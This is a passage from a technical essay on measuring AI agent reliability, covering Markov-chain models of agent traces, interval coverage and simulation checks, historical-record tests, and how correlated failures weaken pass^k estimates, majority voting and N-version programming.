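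Khanal and colleagues plotted reliability decay curves, which show success rate by task length, for ten openly available models on 396 tasks. The average pass rate fell from 76% on tasks of up to 5 minutes to 52% on those of two hours or more. They conclude that reliability falls faster than a constant failure rate would predict. For example, Qwen3 30B passed 75.8% of the shortest tasks. If the 30-to-120-minute tasks are treated as four times as long, a constant failure rate predicts a pass rate of 0.758⁴, or 33%, but the model passed 22%.

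But by the same calculation, eight of the ten models did better than predicted at that length. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model passed 63% of the tasks, while its predicted rate was 30%. The prediction is too low if tasks vary in difficulty, for the same reason that raising an overall pass rate to the power k understates pass^k. The length groups also contained different tasks. The average score for partial completion fell from 0.90 to 0.44 between the shortest and longest software tasks, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for document processing, so the curves partly reflect the type of work.

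A constant rate is therefore a rough guide within the range of lengths tested, but a poor basis for predicting 99% reliability. It also does not account for an agent that retries a failed search or corrects its own mistake.

### From traces to an absorbing Markov chain

An absorbing Markov chain can include loops and retries. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) describes a procedure for building one from traces, but tests it only on synthetic traces.

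The analyst first turns each step into a list of numbers. These can record facts such as the type of tool, whether the step is a retry and any error code, or a language model can produce them by encoding the step's text. A clustering algorithm then groups similar steps, and each group becomes a state, such as "planning" or "tool call". The algorithm starts with every step in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger adds least to the spread within groups. The analyst chooses the number of groups that best separates each step from its nearest neighbouring group.

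Next, the analyst counts how often each state leads to each other state, to success or to failure. Suppose 200 finished traces of a flight-booking agent, all starting with planning, give these counts:

| From | To planning | To tool call | To success | To failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0 | 666 | 150 | 17 | 833 |
| Tool call | 633 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 666 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives the transition probabilities. From planning, the agent goes to a tool call with probability 0.80, to success with probability 0.18, and to failure with probability 0.02. From a tool call, it returns to planning with probability 0.95 and fails with probability 0.05.

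Tran-Truong and Le then smooth the counts by adding 1 to each, so that a transition missing from the traces does not get a probability of zero. The probability of moving from state i to state j becomes (cᵢⱼ + 1)/(cᵢ + m + 2), where cᵢⱼ is the count for that transition, cᵢ is the row total and m is the number of states. The 2 stands for success and failure.

With 200 traces, smoothing lowers the booking agent's estimated eventual success only from 0.750 to 0.745. With 20 traces in similar proportions, it would lower the estimate to 0.71. When failures are rare, smoothing can account for most of the estimated failure rate. If all 200 runs had succeeded, the smoothed chain would still fail about 1% of the time because of the added counts. The example below uses the rounded, unsmoothed probabilities.

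### Success within a step limit and eventual success

The calculation uses Q, the table of probabilities of moving between states that are not endings; r, the column of probabilities of going straight to success from each of those states; and s, a row with a 1 for the starting state and 0 elsewhere. For the booking agent, the planning row of Q is 0 and 0.80, the tool-call row is 0.95 and 0, and r contains 0.18 and 0.

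After t steps, the row sQᵗ gives the probability that the run is still going and in each state. Multiplying it by r gives the probability that the run succeeds on the next step. Adding these products for t = 0 to d − 1 gives the probability of success within d steps. The sum is a geometric series, so it has a closed form:

- Success within d steps: R(d) = s(I − Qᵈ)(I − Q)⁻¹r
- Eventual success: R(∞) = s(I − Q)⁻¹r

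The matrix (I − Q)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix, contains the average number of visits to each state before the run ends. Its planning row is 4.17 and 3.33, so a run averages about four planning steps and three tool calls. Each planning step leads straight to success with probability 0.18, so the probability that a run succeeds is 4.17 × 0.18 = 0.75.

The same answer can be calculated without matrices. In each round of planning and tool use, the agent succeeds with probability 0.18, fails with probability 0.02 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.06, and otherwise returns to planning. Success is three times as likely as failure in every round, so the agent eventually succeeds with probability 0.75.

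The formula for R(d) gives the effect of a step limit:

| Step limit | Succeeded | Failed | Still running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| 40 | 0.75 | 0.25 | below 0.01 |

Doubling the limit from 10 to 20 steps would add 14 percentage points, and doubling it again would add fewer than five. For a limit shorter than the one in the test, the analyst can count the traces that succeeded within it. Longer limits and changes to the agent require the chain.

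Two-thirds of this agent's failures occur at tool calls. If a better tool halved the probability of failure at each call to 0.025, the probability of eventual success would rise from 0.75 to 0.82. To model longer tasks, the analyst might halve the probability of finishing at each planning step to 0.09 and add the other 0.09 to the probability of a tool call, which reduces eventual success to 0.58. Both estimates assume that the agent otherwise behaves the same. But the agent might use a better tool more often, and longer tasks might confuse it in ways that short tasks do not.

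### Simulating the chain

A computer can also estimate these figures by simulating runs. When a run is in planning, the computer draws a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.80 sends the run to a tool call, one between 0.80 and 0.98 ends it in success, and anything higher ends it in failure. After a tool call, the computer draws again, and a number below 0.95 returns the run to planning. The draws continue until the run ends. The share of simulated runs that end in success estimates R(∞).

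With 10,000 simulated runs, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25/10,000), or about 0.004. The formula gives the exact answer for this chain, so simulation mainly checks the arithmetic. Simulation is more useful when the analyst adds something the formula leaves out, such as a tool outage that lasts for several steps.

The Monte Carlo error of 0.004 measures only how closely the simulation approximates the fitted chain. The transition probabilities are estimates from 200 real traces, and another 200 would have given somewhat different estimates. This sampling variation contributes a standard error of about 0.03, so a 95% interval for eventual success runs from roughly 0.69 to 0.81. A million simulated runs would reduce the Monte Carlo error to 0.0004 but would not narrow this interval. If the traces came from repeated runs of a few tasks, the interval for a broader population of tasks would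 be wider.

Tran-Truong and Le estimate this uncertainty with a bootstrap that resamples whole traces and fits a new chain to each sample. They also calculate an interval for each transition probability directly from the transition counts. Estimates for states the agent seldom visits can be very uncertain. In one of their synthetic examples, the estimated probability of going straight from a retry to success was 0.034, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.092.

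For eventual success, the tester would get the same standard error, 0.03, by counting successes in the 200 traces and ignoring the steps. If every run has finished, an unsmoothed chain reproduces the observed pass rate exactly, whatever states the analyst has chosen, because runs leave each state as often as they enter it. The chain therefore doesn't make the estimate of the overall pass rate more precise. Agreement with the observed rate isn't evidence that the chain is correct either, so the tester has to check the chain's assumptions.

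### The choice of states and the agent's memory

The chain assumes that what happens next depends only on the current state. Suppose the booking agent chooses the wrong date on its third step. Its later planning steps and tool calls may look normal, so the chain gives the run the same chance of success as any other. Experiments by Sinha and colleagues show that past errors can also make new ones more likely. In Mittal's tests, shortening the history that models could see made success fall faster with task length, which suggests that the models were using information from well before the latest step.

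Tran-Truong and Le test for memory by comparing the chain with one whose probabilities depend on the last two states. They use the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which combines closeness of fit with a penalty for each extra parameter. With five states, the ordinary chain has 30 free probabilities and the two-step version has up to 150. AIC favors the two-step version only if it raises the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, by more than the number of extra parameters, which is up to 120 here. With few traces, the test may therefore favor the ordinary chain even if the agent's memory matters. The test can also miss the effect of an error made ten steps earlier.

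Better states can help. In *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025), developers define the states, which can record progress, such as whether a code-repair agent has written tests and whether they passed. As the agent works, the software updates a Markov decision process, a related model that separates the agent's choice of action from the action's uncertain result. The software uses this model to estimate the probability of a successful repair and the expected number of cycles. For the booking agent, a developer might divide planning into two states, "date confirmed" and "date not confirmed".

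More detailed states spread the same traces over more transitions, which makes each transition probability less certain. An analyst can fit the chain with several reasonable sets of states and compare the predictions. If the estimated benefit of a better tool varies greatly from one set to another, the traces do not support a single figure.

### Changes during a run

The chain also assumes that transition probabilities are the same at the start of a run and after 50 steps. They may change because the agent gets worse as its history grows, or only appear to change because the analyst has combined tasks of different difficulty.

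Suppose an agent works in rounds, and easy and hard tasks are equally common. On easy tasks, each round has a 36% chance of success and a 4% chance of failure. On hard tasks, the chances are 6% and 4%. The agent eventually succeeds on 90% of easy runs and 60% of hard ones, or 75% overall. A single chain fitted to all the runs would have a 12% chance of success and a 4% chance of failure in each round, because hard tasks contribute four times as many rounds as easy ones. This chain also predicts that 75% of runs eventually succeed, but it predicts that only 44% succeed within five rounds, when the true figure is 54%.

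Tran-Truong and Le look for such errors by comparing the number of steps that successful runs took with the number the chain predicts. They use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, and keep the chain if the p-value is above 0.05. A wrong chain can therefore pass when there are few traces. Their simulations showed that the test can also miss memory, so they also require the chain to pass the AIC comparison. A more direct check is to count transitions separately for early and late steps, and for each type of task. If the probabilities differ by more than their uncertainty, the analyst needs separate chains or a model in which the probabilities change.

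### Unfinished runs

With a limit of 10 steps, a quarter of the booking agent's runs would be unfinished. Counting them as failures is correct if the claim is about success within 10 steps. If the claim is about eventual success, counting them as failures gives a lower bound of 56%, and counting them as successes gives an upper bound of 81%.

Tran-Truong and Le keep the transitions from an unfinished run and add no ending. They expect this to somewhat underestimate the chances of success and failure when many runs are unfinished, and in their case study fewer than 10% were. The method is sound if the chain describes the agent correctly and the step limit was the only reason for stopping. When tasks vary, it can overestimate success. For the mixture of easy and hard tasks, stopping every run after five rounds would give an estimated eventual success of 81% instead of 75%, because most of the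 unfinished runs are on hard tasks.

How the analyst should treat a stopped run also depends on why it stopped. The test software used by Khanal and colleagues ends a run if the agent makes the same tool call with the same inputs three times within six steps. The analyst should count such a run as a failure, because it stopped for going badly, and treating it like a run that merely reached a step limit would overstate the agent's reliability.

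## Testing estimation methods against known and held-out outcomes

If an analyst mishandles unfinished runs, for example, the resulting estimate may be wrong without any sign of it in the real traces. The analyst can see such an error directly by generating artificial traces from a known true value and comparing the estimate with that value. Another check is to hold out some real results, estimate from the rest, and compare the estimate with the held-out results.

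### A known-truth study of the refund agent

*Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* recommends that researchers decide on the aims, the rules that generate the data, the quantity to estimate, the methods to compare and the measures of performance before they start. In a study of the refund agent, each repetition could draw 100 new tasks from the population of customer requests, with a true pass rate of 0.90, and simulate eight runs of each task. The analyst would record the method's estimate, its interval and its decision to accept or reject the agent, then compare several thousand of these records with the true pass rate.

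The table gives approximate results for two methods. One uses the binomial formula, which treats all 800 runs as independent. The other calculates the standard error from the spread of the 100 task pass rates.

| Measure | Binomial formula | Spread of task pass rates |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Coverage of the 95% interval | 66% | 94% |
| Wrong acceptances | 23% | 8% |

Bias, the difference between the average estimate and the truth, is zero for both methods here. The binomial intervals are too narrow, but this is visible only in the coverage. The last row assumes that the shop accepts an agent if the one-sided 95% upper bound on its failure rate is below 10%. This agent fails on exactly 10% of requests, so accepting it is a mistake. A correct method would make that mistake 5% of the time, and even the better method makes it slightly more often because 100 tasks are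 too few for the normal approximation to be exact.

The analyst should also measure wrong rejections. If only 10% of requests were uncertain, the agent's failure rate would be 5%, half the shop's limit. The better method would still reject this agent about 12% of the time, and testing more tasks would reduce that share.

In a study of pass^4, estimates made by raising each task's observed pass rate to the fourth power would be biased upward, averaging 0.822 when the true value is 0.8125.

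The results depend on what the analyst wants to estimate. If the analyst used the same 100 tasks in every repetition and wanted to estimate only the pass rate on those tasks, the binomial interval would contain the true pass rate about 99% of the time.

An analyst needs 1,900 repetitions (0.95 × 0.05/0.005²) to estimate a coverage of 95% with a Monte Carlo standard error of half a percentage point. *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology* reviewed 100 articles with simulation studies and found that many did not justify their number of repetitions or report Monte Carlo error.

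Choosing what the simulation should treat as true is harder, because a method may work well for the refund agent and badly for an agent whose runs fail together. *Using simulation studies* reviewed medical statistics research and found 97 studies that generated data from a statistical model, 69 of which based none of the model's values on real data. *Using Monte Carlo experiments to select meta‐analytic estimators* tested 11 methods in four previously published simulation designs, because earlier studies had often recommended a single method after trying only a few conditions. Those simulations could not show which conditions resembled real data.

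A tester can base artificial agents on the task pass rates of a real agent, then vary the share of uncertain tasks, the number of runs and the dependence between runs. Some of these agents should be unrealistically difficult for the estimation method, because they show where it stops working.

### Coverage in small evaluations

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested intervals for language-model evaluations on simulated data with known success rates. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the normal approximation behind the Wald interval. They drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 datasets. They repeated the experiment five times, and the standard error of the estimated coverage was about 0.1 percentage points or less.

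With 100 questions, the 95% Wald interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and its coverage was lower with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals also had less than the intended coverage. Wilson and Bayesian intervals had close to the intended coverage at every sample size, while Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

The 92.5% coverage is an average over all true rates, and the Wald interval does much worse for reliable agents. For 100 independent runs, its coverage calculated from binomial probabilities is 88% when the true rate is 0.95 and only 63% when it is 0.99. At 0.99, more than a third of these 100-run tests contain no failures, which gives a Wald interval of zero width. The Wilson interval covers a true rate of 0.99 about 92% of the time, and the Clopper–Pearson interval 98%. A tester who wants to claim 99% reliability should therefore check coverage at true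 rates near 0.99 rather than the average.

Bowyer and colleagues also generated questions in groups, with a separate success rate for each group. Clustered standard errors, which are meant for such data, still gave too little coverage in small datasets. Only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups achieved the intended coverage at every dataset size.

That method had an advantage because its model had generated the data. Bowyer and colleagues partly addressed this by drawing the true rates from other distributions or fixing them at 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95. The grouped Bayesian intervals still performed well, but the Bayesian intervals for ungrouped questions became too wide when there was little data. These checks all kept the assumed form of the grouping, so they do not show how well the method would perform if real tasks were related in some other way.

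### Simulation-based calibration

A Bayesian method begins with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each pass rate is before the test. It then updates the prior with the test results to produce a posterior distribution. For complicated models, a computer can only approximate the posterior, usually by drawing random values from it, and the program may contain mistakes. Bowyer and colleagues' intervals for grouped questions come from such an approximation.

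Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018) describe a general test for Bayesian inference programs in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*. They point out that testing a program against one known true value is not enough, because a correct 95% interval misses the true value in about one test out of 20, and a faulty program that produces far too wide an interval will nearly always include it.

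The analyst draws a new true pass rate from the prior for each simulation. Suppose the prior is uniform between 0 and 1, and the first draw is 0.62. The analyst simulates ten runs at that rate, gets seven successes, and then draws 99 values from the posterior. If 34 of them are below 0.62, the true rate has rank 34. The analyst repeats this with new true rates and new data, perhaps 400 times, and plots a histogram of the ranks.

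If the program is correct, every rank from 0 to 99 is equally likely. The true rate and the 99 values all come from the same distribution once the data are fixed, so the true rate is as likely to be the lowest as the highest or anything in between. The shape of an uneven histogram suggests what has gone wrong:

- A U shape means that the posteriors are too narrow, so the truth often falls near or beyond their edges.
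- A hump in the middle means that they are too wide.
- Too many high ranks mean that the posteriors are too low, and too many low ranks mean that they are too high.

The usual version of this test would pass a program that ignored the data and always returned the prior, because the truth and the 99 values would still come from the same distribution. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) solve this in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* by ranking a quantity that also depends on the data. A good choice is the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed results at a given pass rate. The true rate tends to have a higher likelihood than random draws from the prior, so a program that ignores the data produces too many high ranks.

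Even with this correction, the analyst generates the data from the same model that the program fits. The test can therefore find a faulty calculation, but if the model treats the agent's runs as independent and they actually fail together, the test cannot detect the error.

### Testing the Markov model on artificial traces

In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Tran-Truong and Le tested their procedure in stages, the first of which checks only the formula for eventual success. They generated 500 random chains at each of five sizes, from 5 states to 500, and compared the formula with 100,000 simulated runs per chain. Every difference was below their threshold of 0.05. This threshold is loose, since a formula that was wrong by 0.02 could have passed even though the Monte Carlo standard error with 100,000 runs is at most 0.0016.

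The next stage tests the two checks that a fitted chain must pass: the Kolmogorov–Smirnov comparison of success times and the AIC comparison with a chain whose transitions depend on the last two states.

The combined procedure accepted the chain on all 30 sets of 300 traces from a true one-step chain. On 15 sets from a process with strong two-step memory, the comparison of success times rejected none of the wrong chains, while the AIC rejected all 15. This suggests that a chain can predict when runs succeed and still be wrong about the steps they take. The AIC rejected every wrong chain by a wide margin, so this experiment does not show whether it would detect weaker memory.

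The last stage tests the whole procedure, including the grouping of steps into states. Tran-Truong and Le created seven artificial agent systems, with states modelled on a published catalogue of failures in multi-agent systems. They generated 400 traces from each, added noise to every step's description and cut about 5% of the traces short. For each system, they fitted a chain to 200 traces and compared its predictions with the other 200. For step limits up to 50, the largest gap between predicted and observed success was 0.053, and the median of the seven systems' largest gaps was 0.048.

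Chance alone would produce a typical difference of up to 0.05 between the success rates of two sets of 200 traces. The gaps are therefore about as small as this test could produce, but the test could miss a real error of two or three percentage points.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test used to compare success times also seems to reject chains too rarely. If a chain is correct, the test's p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the seven held-out comparisons they were all above 0.77, which would happen by chance about 3 times in 100,000. This is probably because the test assumes continuous measurements, while step counts are whole numbers with many ties. Passing the test is therefore weaker evidence that a chain is correct than it would be if the p-values were accurate.

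The held-out traces came from a true Markov chain, just like the traces used for fitting, so the experiment shows only that the procedure can recover such a chain when one exists. Tran-Truong and Le acknowledge that they could not test whether real agents behave like a Markov chain, because they had no real traces with enough detail about each step.

With real traces, a developer could fit a chain to runs cut off at 10 steps, use it to predict success within 20 steps, and compare the prediction with the full runs. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would tend to make the prediction too high, a problem that could not show up in artificial traces from a single chain.

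### Using a large set of real results as the truth

Testers can also check an estimation method against real results. If they have results for a large pool of tasks, they know the pass rate on the whole pool, so they can draw small samples from it, compute an interval from each, and count how often the intervals contain that rate. These samples reflect the patterns in the real results, including ones the testers did not think to simulate.

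Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the ordinary 95% interval on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems, many of which are variants of the same template. A small mathematics model answered each problem 64 times. Qiu then drew samples of 100 problems from this pool, 1,000 times for each sampling design. When every problem came from a different template, the interval contained the pool's pass rate 99% of the time. When the sample had ten variants of each of ten templates, the interval contained it only 51% of the time. The interval's width hardly changed, so a tester with a single sample would have had no warning that the interval was unreliable.

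Qiu also tested whether earlier results could predict this loss of precision. Data from 15 original questions predicted that using ten templates would make the standard deviation of the score 3.49 times as large, and the measured ratio on other questions was 3.52. Both figures are medians over 20 ways of dividing the questions. For this design, most individual predictions were within about 16% of the measured value. A simpler textbook formula predicted a ratio of 2.77 because it left out how much of the limited pool each sample used up.

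Such a test depends on how well the two parts of the data are separated. Qiu first divided the templates separately at each difficulty level. But templates at different levels came from the same original questions, so most of the questions in one part also appeared in the other. Dividing by original question instead did not change the results for single attempts. For pass@16 with ten templates, coverage of the corrected interval fell from 80% to 76%, although the new division may have caused some of this fall by leaving fewer distinct questions for making the prediction. For the refund agent, the equivalent precaution is to keep all tasks derived from the same customer complaint in the same part.

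A formula can also predict an outcome correctly when its explanation is wrong. Qiu applied the same formula to MATH-500, another set of mathematics problems, treating each combination of subject and difficulty as a shared source. The formula predicted the loss of precision fairly well, but the loss occurred because the mix of subjects and difficulty levels changed from sample to sample. Keeping the mix fixed removed the loss.

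### Predicting later cases from earlier ones

Qiu's tests compared estimates with the pass rate on an existing pool. A shop needs to know how its agent will perform with next month's customers, so a more demanding test fits a model to earlier cases and checks it on later ones. Pal and Bhattacharya did this in *The Stochastic Gap* (2026), using a multinational company's purchasing records, which contain 251,734 cases and about 1.6 million events, such as creating an order, recording a delivery and clearing an invoice. They built a simulated agent from the earliest 80% of cases and tested it on the latest 20%, about 50,000.

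The agent is a table of past frequencies, with no language model. Each of its 668 states combines the current activity, the type of item, the rule for checking the invoice, the value of the order, and whether a person or a computer handled the last step. In each state, the agent chooses the action that most often came next in past cases. It hands the decision to a person if the state has fewer than 50 past examples, if the value at stake is too high, or if past actions varied too much. Pal and Bhattacharya measured this variation by entropy, where a limit of 2 bits corresponds to four equally likely actions.

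The predicted accuracy of a step is the share of past cases in which the most common action came next. Multiplying these accuracies across the steps of a case predicts how often the agent completes the whole case without a mismatch, counting any step handed to a person as correct. The table shows the results on the later cases.

| Entropy limit | Step accuracy, predicted | Step accuracy, realised | Cases without mismatch, predicted | Cases without mismatch, realised | Cases without mismatch or handover | Handovers per case |
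|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 bits | 72.1% | 68.4% | 52.0% | 55.6% | 3.3% | 3.02 |
| 2 bits | 67.5% | 63.7% | 40.4% | 49.6% | 16.1% | 2.26 |
| 2.25 bits | 65.4% | 61.5% | 35.4% | 45.2% | 23.1% | 1.90 |

The prediction for single steps differed from the realised accuracy by 3.4 points on average and never by more than 4. The gap is small but too consistent to be noise, given the number of decisions. The purchasing process may have changed over time, which a random split of the cases would have hidden.

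The predicted success rate for whole cases was too low. Multiplying the step probabilities assumes that steps succeed independently. In practice, cases that follow the routine path tend to stay on it, so correct steps cluster in the same cases. The model overestimated step accuracy, so a tester who checked only that would have wrongly expected it to overestimate success on whole cases too.

With the 2-bit limit, the agent handled 42.3% of the later cases without a handover. Only 16.1% of all cases had no handover and matched the record at every step, so the agent departed from the record at least once in more than 60% of the cases it handled alone. A company that counted only the cases without handovers would greatly overestimate how much work the agent could do the way the staff did it.

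However, a mismatch is not necessarily a failure. The record contains only what the company did, and another action may have been just as good. If a clerk recorded a delivery before an invoice, an agent that recorded them in the opposite order would produce a mismatch even if the order made no difference. The record may also contain mistakes, and copying one counts as a success. The rate at which the agent would complete purchases correctly could therefore be higher or lower than 16.1%.

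The agent's choices also have no effect on later steps of the test. After a mismatch, the next decision starts from the state that the real case reached, as if the agent had chosen the recorded action. A deployed agent that paid an invoice too early would have to continue from there, and might recover or make further mistakes that the historical test cannot measure. Pal and Bhattacharya describe the test as a form of imitation and do not regard it as a substitute for testing a deployed system.

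### Which errors each test can detect

The purchasing records showed dependence between steps that an artificial Markov chain would have lacked, but they could not be used to measure coverage.

| Test | Errors it can detect | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Formula against simulated runs | Mistakes in the formula or its code | A model that does not describe the agent |
| Known-truth study | Bias, poor coverage and wrong decisions in the simulated conditions | The same faults in conditions nobody simulated |
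| Simulation-based calibration | Faulty computation of a Bayesian posterior | A prior or model that does not fit real data |
| Samples from a pool of real results | Intervals that ignore patterns in the results, such as related tasks | A pool that differs from real use |
| Prediction of later real cases | Changes over time and dependence between steps | Mistakes in the record and the effects of the agent's own actions |

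## When failures are not independent

Multiplying the success rates of separate steps gave the wrong rate for whole purchasing cases, because correct steps clustered in the same cases. Any reliability figure that combines several probabilities can go wrong in this way. Two events are independent if learning that one happened does not change the probability of the other. Only then is the probability of both equal to the product of their separate probabilities. For an agent, the assumption can concern runs, steps or components:

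- Repeated runs of a task are independent if success in one run does not change the chance of success in another. A payment system outage that lasts through both runs would make them fail together.
- Steps within a run are independent if getting one step right does not change the chance of getting the next one right. An order number misread at the start can spoil every later step.
- Components or agents that check one another are independent if the checker errs no more often on the requests that the agent gets wrong than on other requests. An ambiguous refund policy can mislead both.

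### Repeated runs and uneven tasks

Raising an overall pass rate to the power k ignores task difficulty, a shared cause present in almost every test. If the refund agent fails once on a task picked at random, the task is probably hard, so another failure on it is more likely. Jensen's inequality, a general result about averages of curved functions, shows whether this raises or lowers pass^k and pass@k.

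Let pᵢ be the agent's success probability on task i, and let μ be the average of these probabilities. For k of 2 or more, the curve xᵏ bends upwards between 0 and 1, so it never falls below its tangent at μ:

xᵏ ≥ μᵏ + kμᵏ⁻¹(x − μ)

Now substitute pᵢ for x and average over the tasks. The last term disappears because the average of pᵢ − μ is zero, which leaves:

Average of pᵢᵏ ≥ μᵏ

The left side is the true pass^k and the right side is the independent formula. They are equal only if every task has the same success probability. The same argument applies to the failure probabilities, so the average of (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ is at least (1 − μ)ᵏ. Since pass@k is 1 minus that average, variation between tasks lowers pass@k.

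When k is 2, the gap is exactly the variance between tasks, so pass^2 for the refund agent is 0.81 + 0.04 = 0.85. The gap is much larger for eight runs, where pass^8 is 0.80 but the independent formula gives 0.43. The agent fails all eight runs on about one task in 1,280, compared with one in 100 million under the independent formula.

The higher pass^8 does not mean that the agent is reliable for users with hard tasks. If the uncertain tasks are again the two-order requests, a customer who repeats a single-order request eight times always gets eight correct results, while a customer who repeats a two-order request has a 0.4% chance of getting eight. The 80% pass^8 is an average across customers, and no individual customer has that chance. Retrying also helps less than it would if failures were independent, because after one failure the next attempt succeeds 50% of the time instead of 90%.

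If the outcomes of two runs of a randomly chosen task have correlation ρ, then n runs of that task estimate the agent's reliability as precisely as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent runs. For the refund agent, ρ is 0.04/0.09, or 0.44, so eight runs of one task are about as informative as two runs on different tasks.

Runs can depend on each other even when the task is fixed. Suppose an agent makes no mistakes of its own, but its payment system is down 10% of the time, in outages long enough to affect eight consecutive runs. If the tester launches all eight runs together, pass^8 and pass@8 are both 0.90. If the tester spreads them over eight days with unrelated outages, pass^8 is 0.43 and pass@8 is almost 1. Both results are correct, the first for a customer who retries immediately and the second for one who waits until the next day.

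A tester can look for shared causes of failure by recording when each run started and checking whether failures of the same task coincide more often within a batch of runs than between batches.

### Errors that spread through a run

Multiplying the success probabilities of an agent's steps gives the exact probability that all of them succeed if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. Errors arise when an analyst uses a different success rate.

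Suppose the refund agent finds the wrong order 5% of the time. It miscalculates the refund 2% of the time with the right order and 60% of the time with the wrong one. Overall, it miscalculates 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 4.9% of refunds. A tester who checked the calculation step alone, using correct orders, would report 2%.

The probability that both steps are right is 0.95 × 0.98, or 93.1%. Multiplying the two overall success rates gives 0.95 × 0.951, or 90.3%, which is too low because many of the errors occur in the same runs. The rate from the isolated test therefore gives the correct probability of complete success but greatly understates how often the agent miscalculates refunds in use.

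*A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates a component's own errors from those triggered by an earlier component. In its model, each component produces its own errors at a constant rate, and each upstream error raises the component's total error rate by an amount that fades exponentially. The cause of each error is not recorded, so the model estimates the probability that an upstream error triggered it.

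They first tested the method on artificial data. Two upstream components each made 0.2 errors per unit of time, and each of these errors triggered 0.3 downstream errors on average. The downstream component also made 0.5 errors of its own per unit of time, so about a fifth of its errors came from upstream. Using the whole record of 5,000 time units, the method estimated the component's own rate at 0.48. A faster version divided the record into 500 short windows and ignored any effect that crossed from one window to the next. It estimated the component's own rate at 0.53 and the average number of downstream errors triggered by each upstream error at 0.25, because it attributed some triggered errors to the downstream component itself. An analyst who reviews an agent's trace in short pieces could make the same mistake.

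In a second test, they simulated a self-driving car that combines camera and laser-scanner detections to locate objects. They injected detection errors at rates based on published results for snow, rain and fog. They fitted several models to the first 180 seconds and predicted the number of location errors in the next 20, repeating each scenario 30 times. When the injected errors continued throughout, models without error propagation predicted about as well as the one that included it. When the errors came in bursts, the propagation model was clearly better.

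The final 20 seconds fell inside a burst, which put models that averaged over calm and bad periods at a disadvantage, but a deployed system could face the same situation. A component's average error rate may predict well while conditions stay the same but poorly when an upstream tool suddenly gets worse.

### Majority voting

Developers sometimes try to improve reliability by asking several agents the same question and taking the majority answer. Suppose three agents decide whether to approve a refund, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two err or all three do:

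3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

Suppose an ambiguous policy makes all three agents wrong on 2% of requests. Each agent's total error rate stays at 10% if it errs independently on about 8.2% of the remaining requests. The majority is then wrong on 0.02 + 0.98 × (3 × 0.082² × 0.918 + 0.082³), or 3.9% of requests. If the agents' errors always coincide, the majority is wrong on 10% of requests, the same as a single agent.

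| How the agents err | Majority of three wrong | Majority of five wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| With a shared cause on 2% of requests | 3.9% | 2.5% |
| Always together | 10% | 10% |

Adding agents can remove independent errors but not shared ones, so in the middle row, no number of agents can reduce the error rate below 2%.

A single checker has the same weakness. If an agent and its checker each err on 10% of requests and their errors are independent, both err on 1% of requests. If the same shared cause affects 2% of requests, both err on 2.7%. The correlation between their errors is only 0.18, but it makes undetected errors more than twice as common.

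### Separately written programs

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the programs vote on each output. The expected benefit depends on the teams making different mistakes.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently, using 27 programs written by students at two universities. Each program used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked separately, all from the same specification, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further tests and compared the outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

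Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of tests. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent. On two of those tests, eight programs failed.

Some of the shared mistakes were mathematical. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, so rounding gave wrong answers in borderline cases. More than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a line but forgot one of the two ways this can happen. That mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed all 37 tests that the second failed. Programmers at different universities made some of the same mistakes, so separate teaching had not prevented them.

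Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had originally concluded only that the independence assumption failed for this problem, so voting might give less reliability than the theory predicted but could still be useful.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. It combined 23 models with five harnesses and three programming languages to generate 69 programs, of which 48 passed the initial tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. The paper traced many of these failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, which every agent has to interpret regardless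 of its model or programming language.

Voting still helped on average. Ron and colleagues evaluated all 17,296 groups of three programs. On average, a single program failed on 387 tests in a million, and a group of three failed on 131. If the programs had failed independently, the 115 expected joint failures would have been spread over 1,128 pairs of programs, so an average group of three would have failed on fewer than one test in a million.

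The average also combines two very different sets of groups. Voting produced no failures in 11,844 of the groups. The remaining groups, almost a third of the total, averaged about 416 failures, slightly more than a single program did. A developer who picked three programs at random would probably get a group with no failures, but might get one no more reliable than a single program.

### Shared errors among language models

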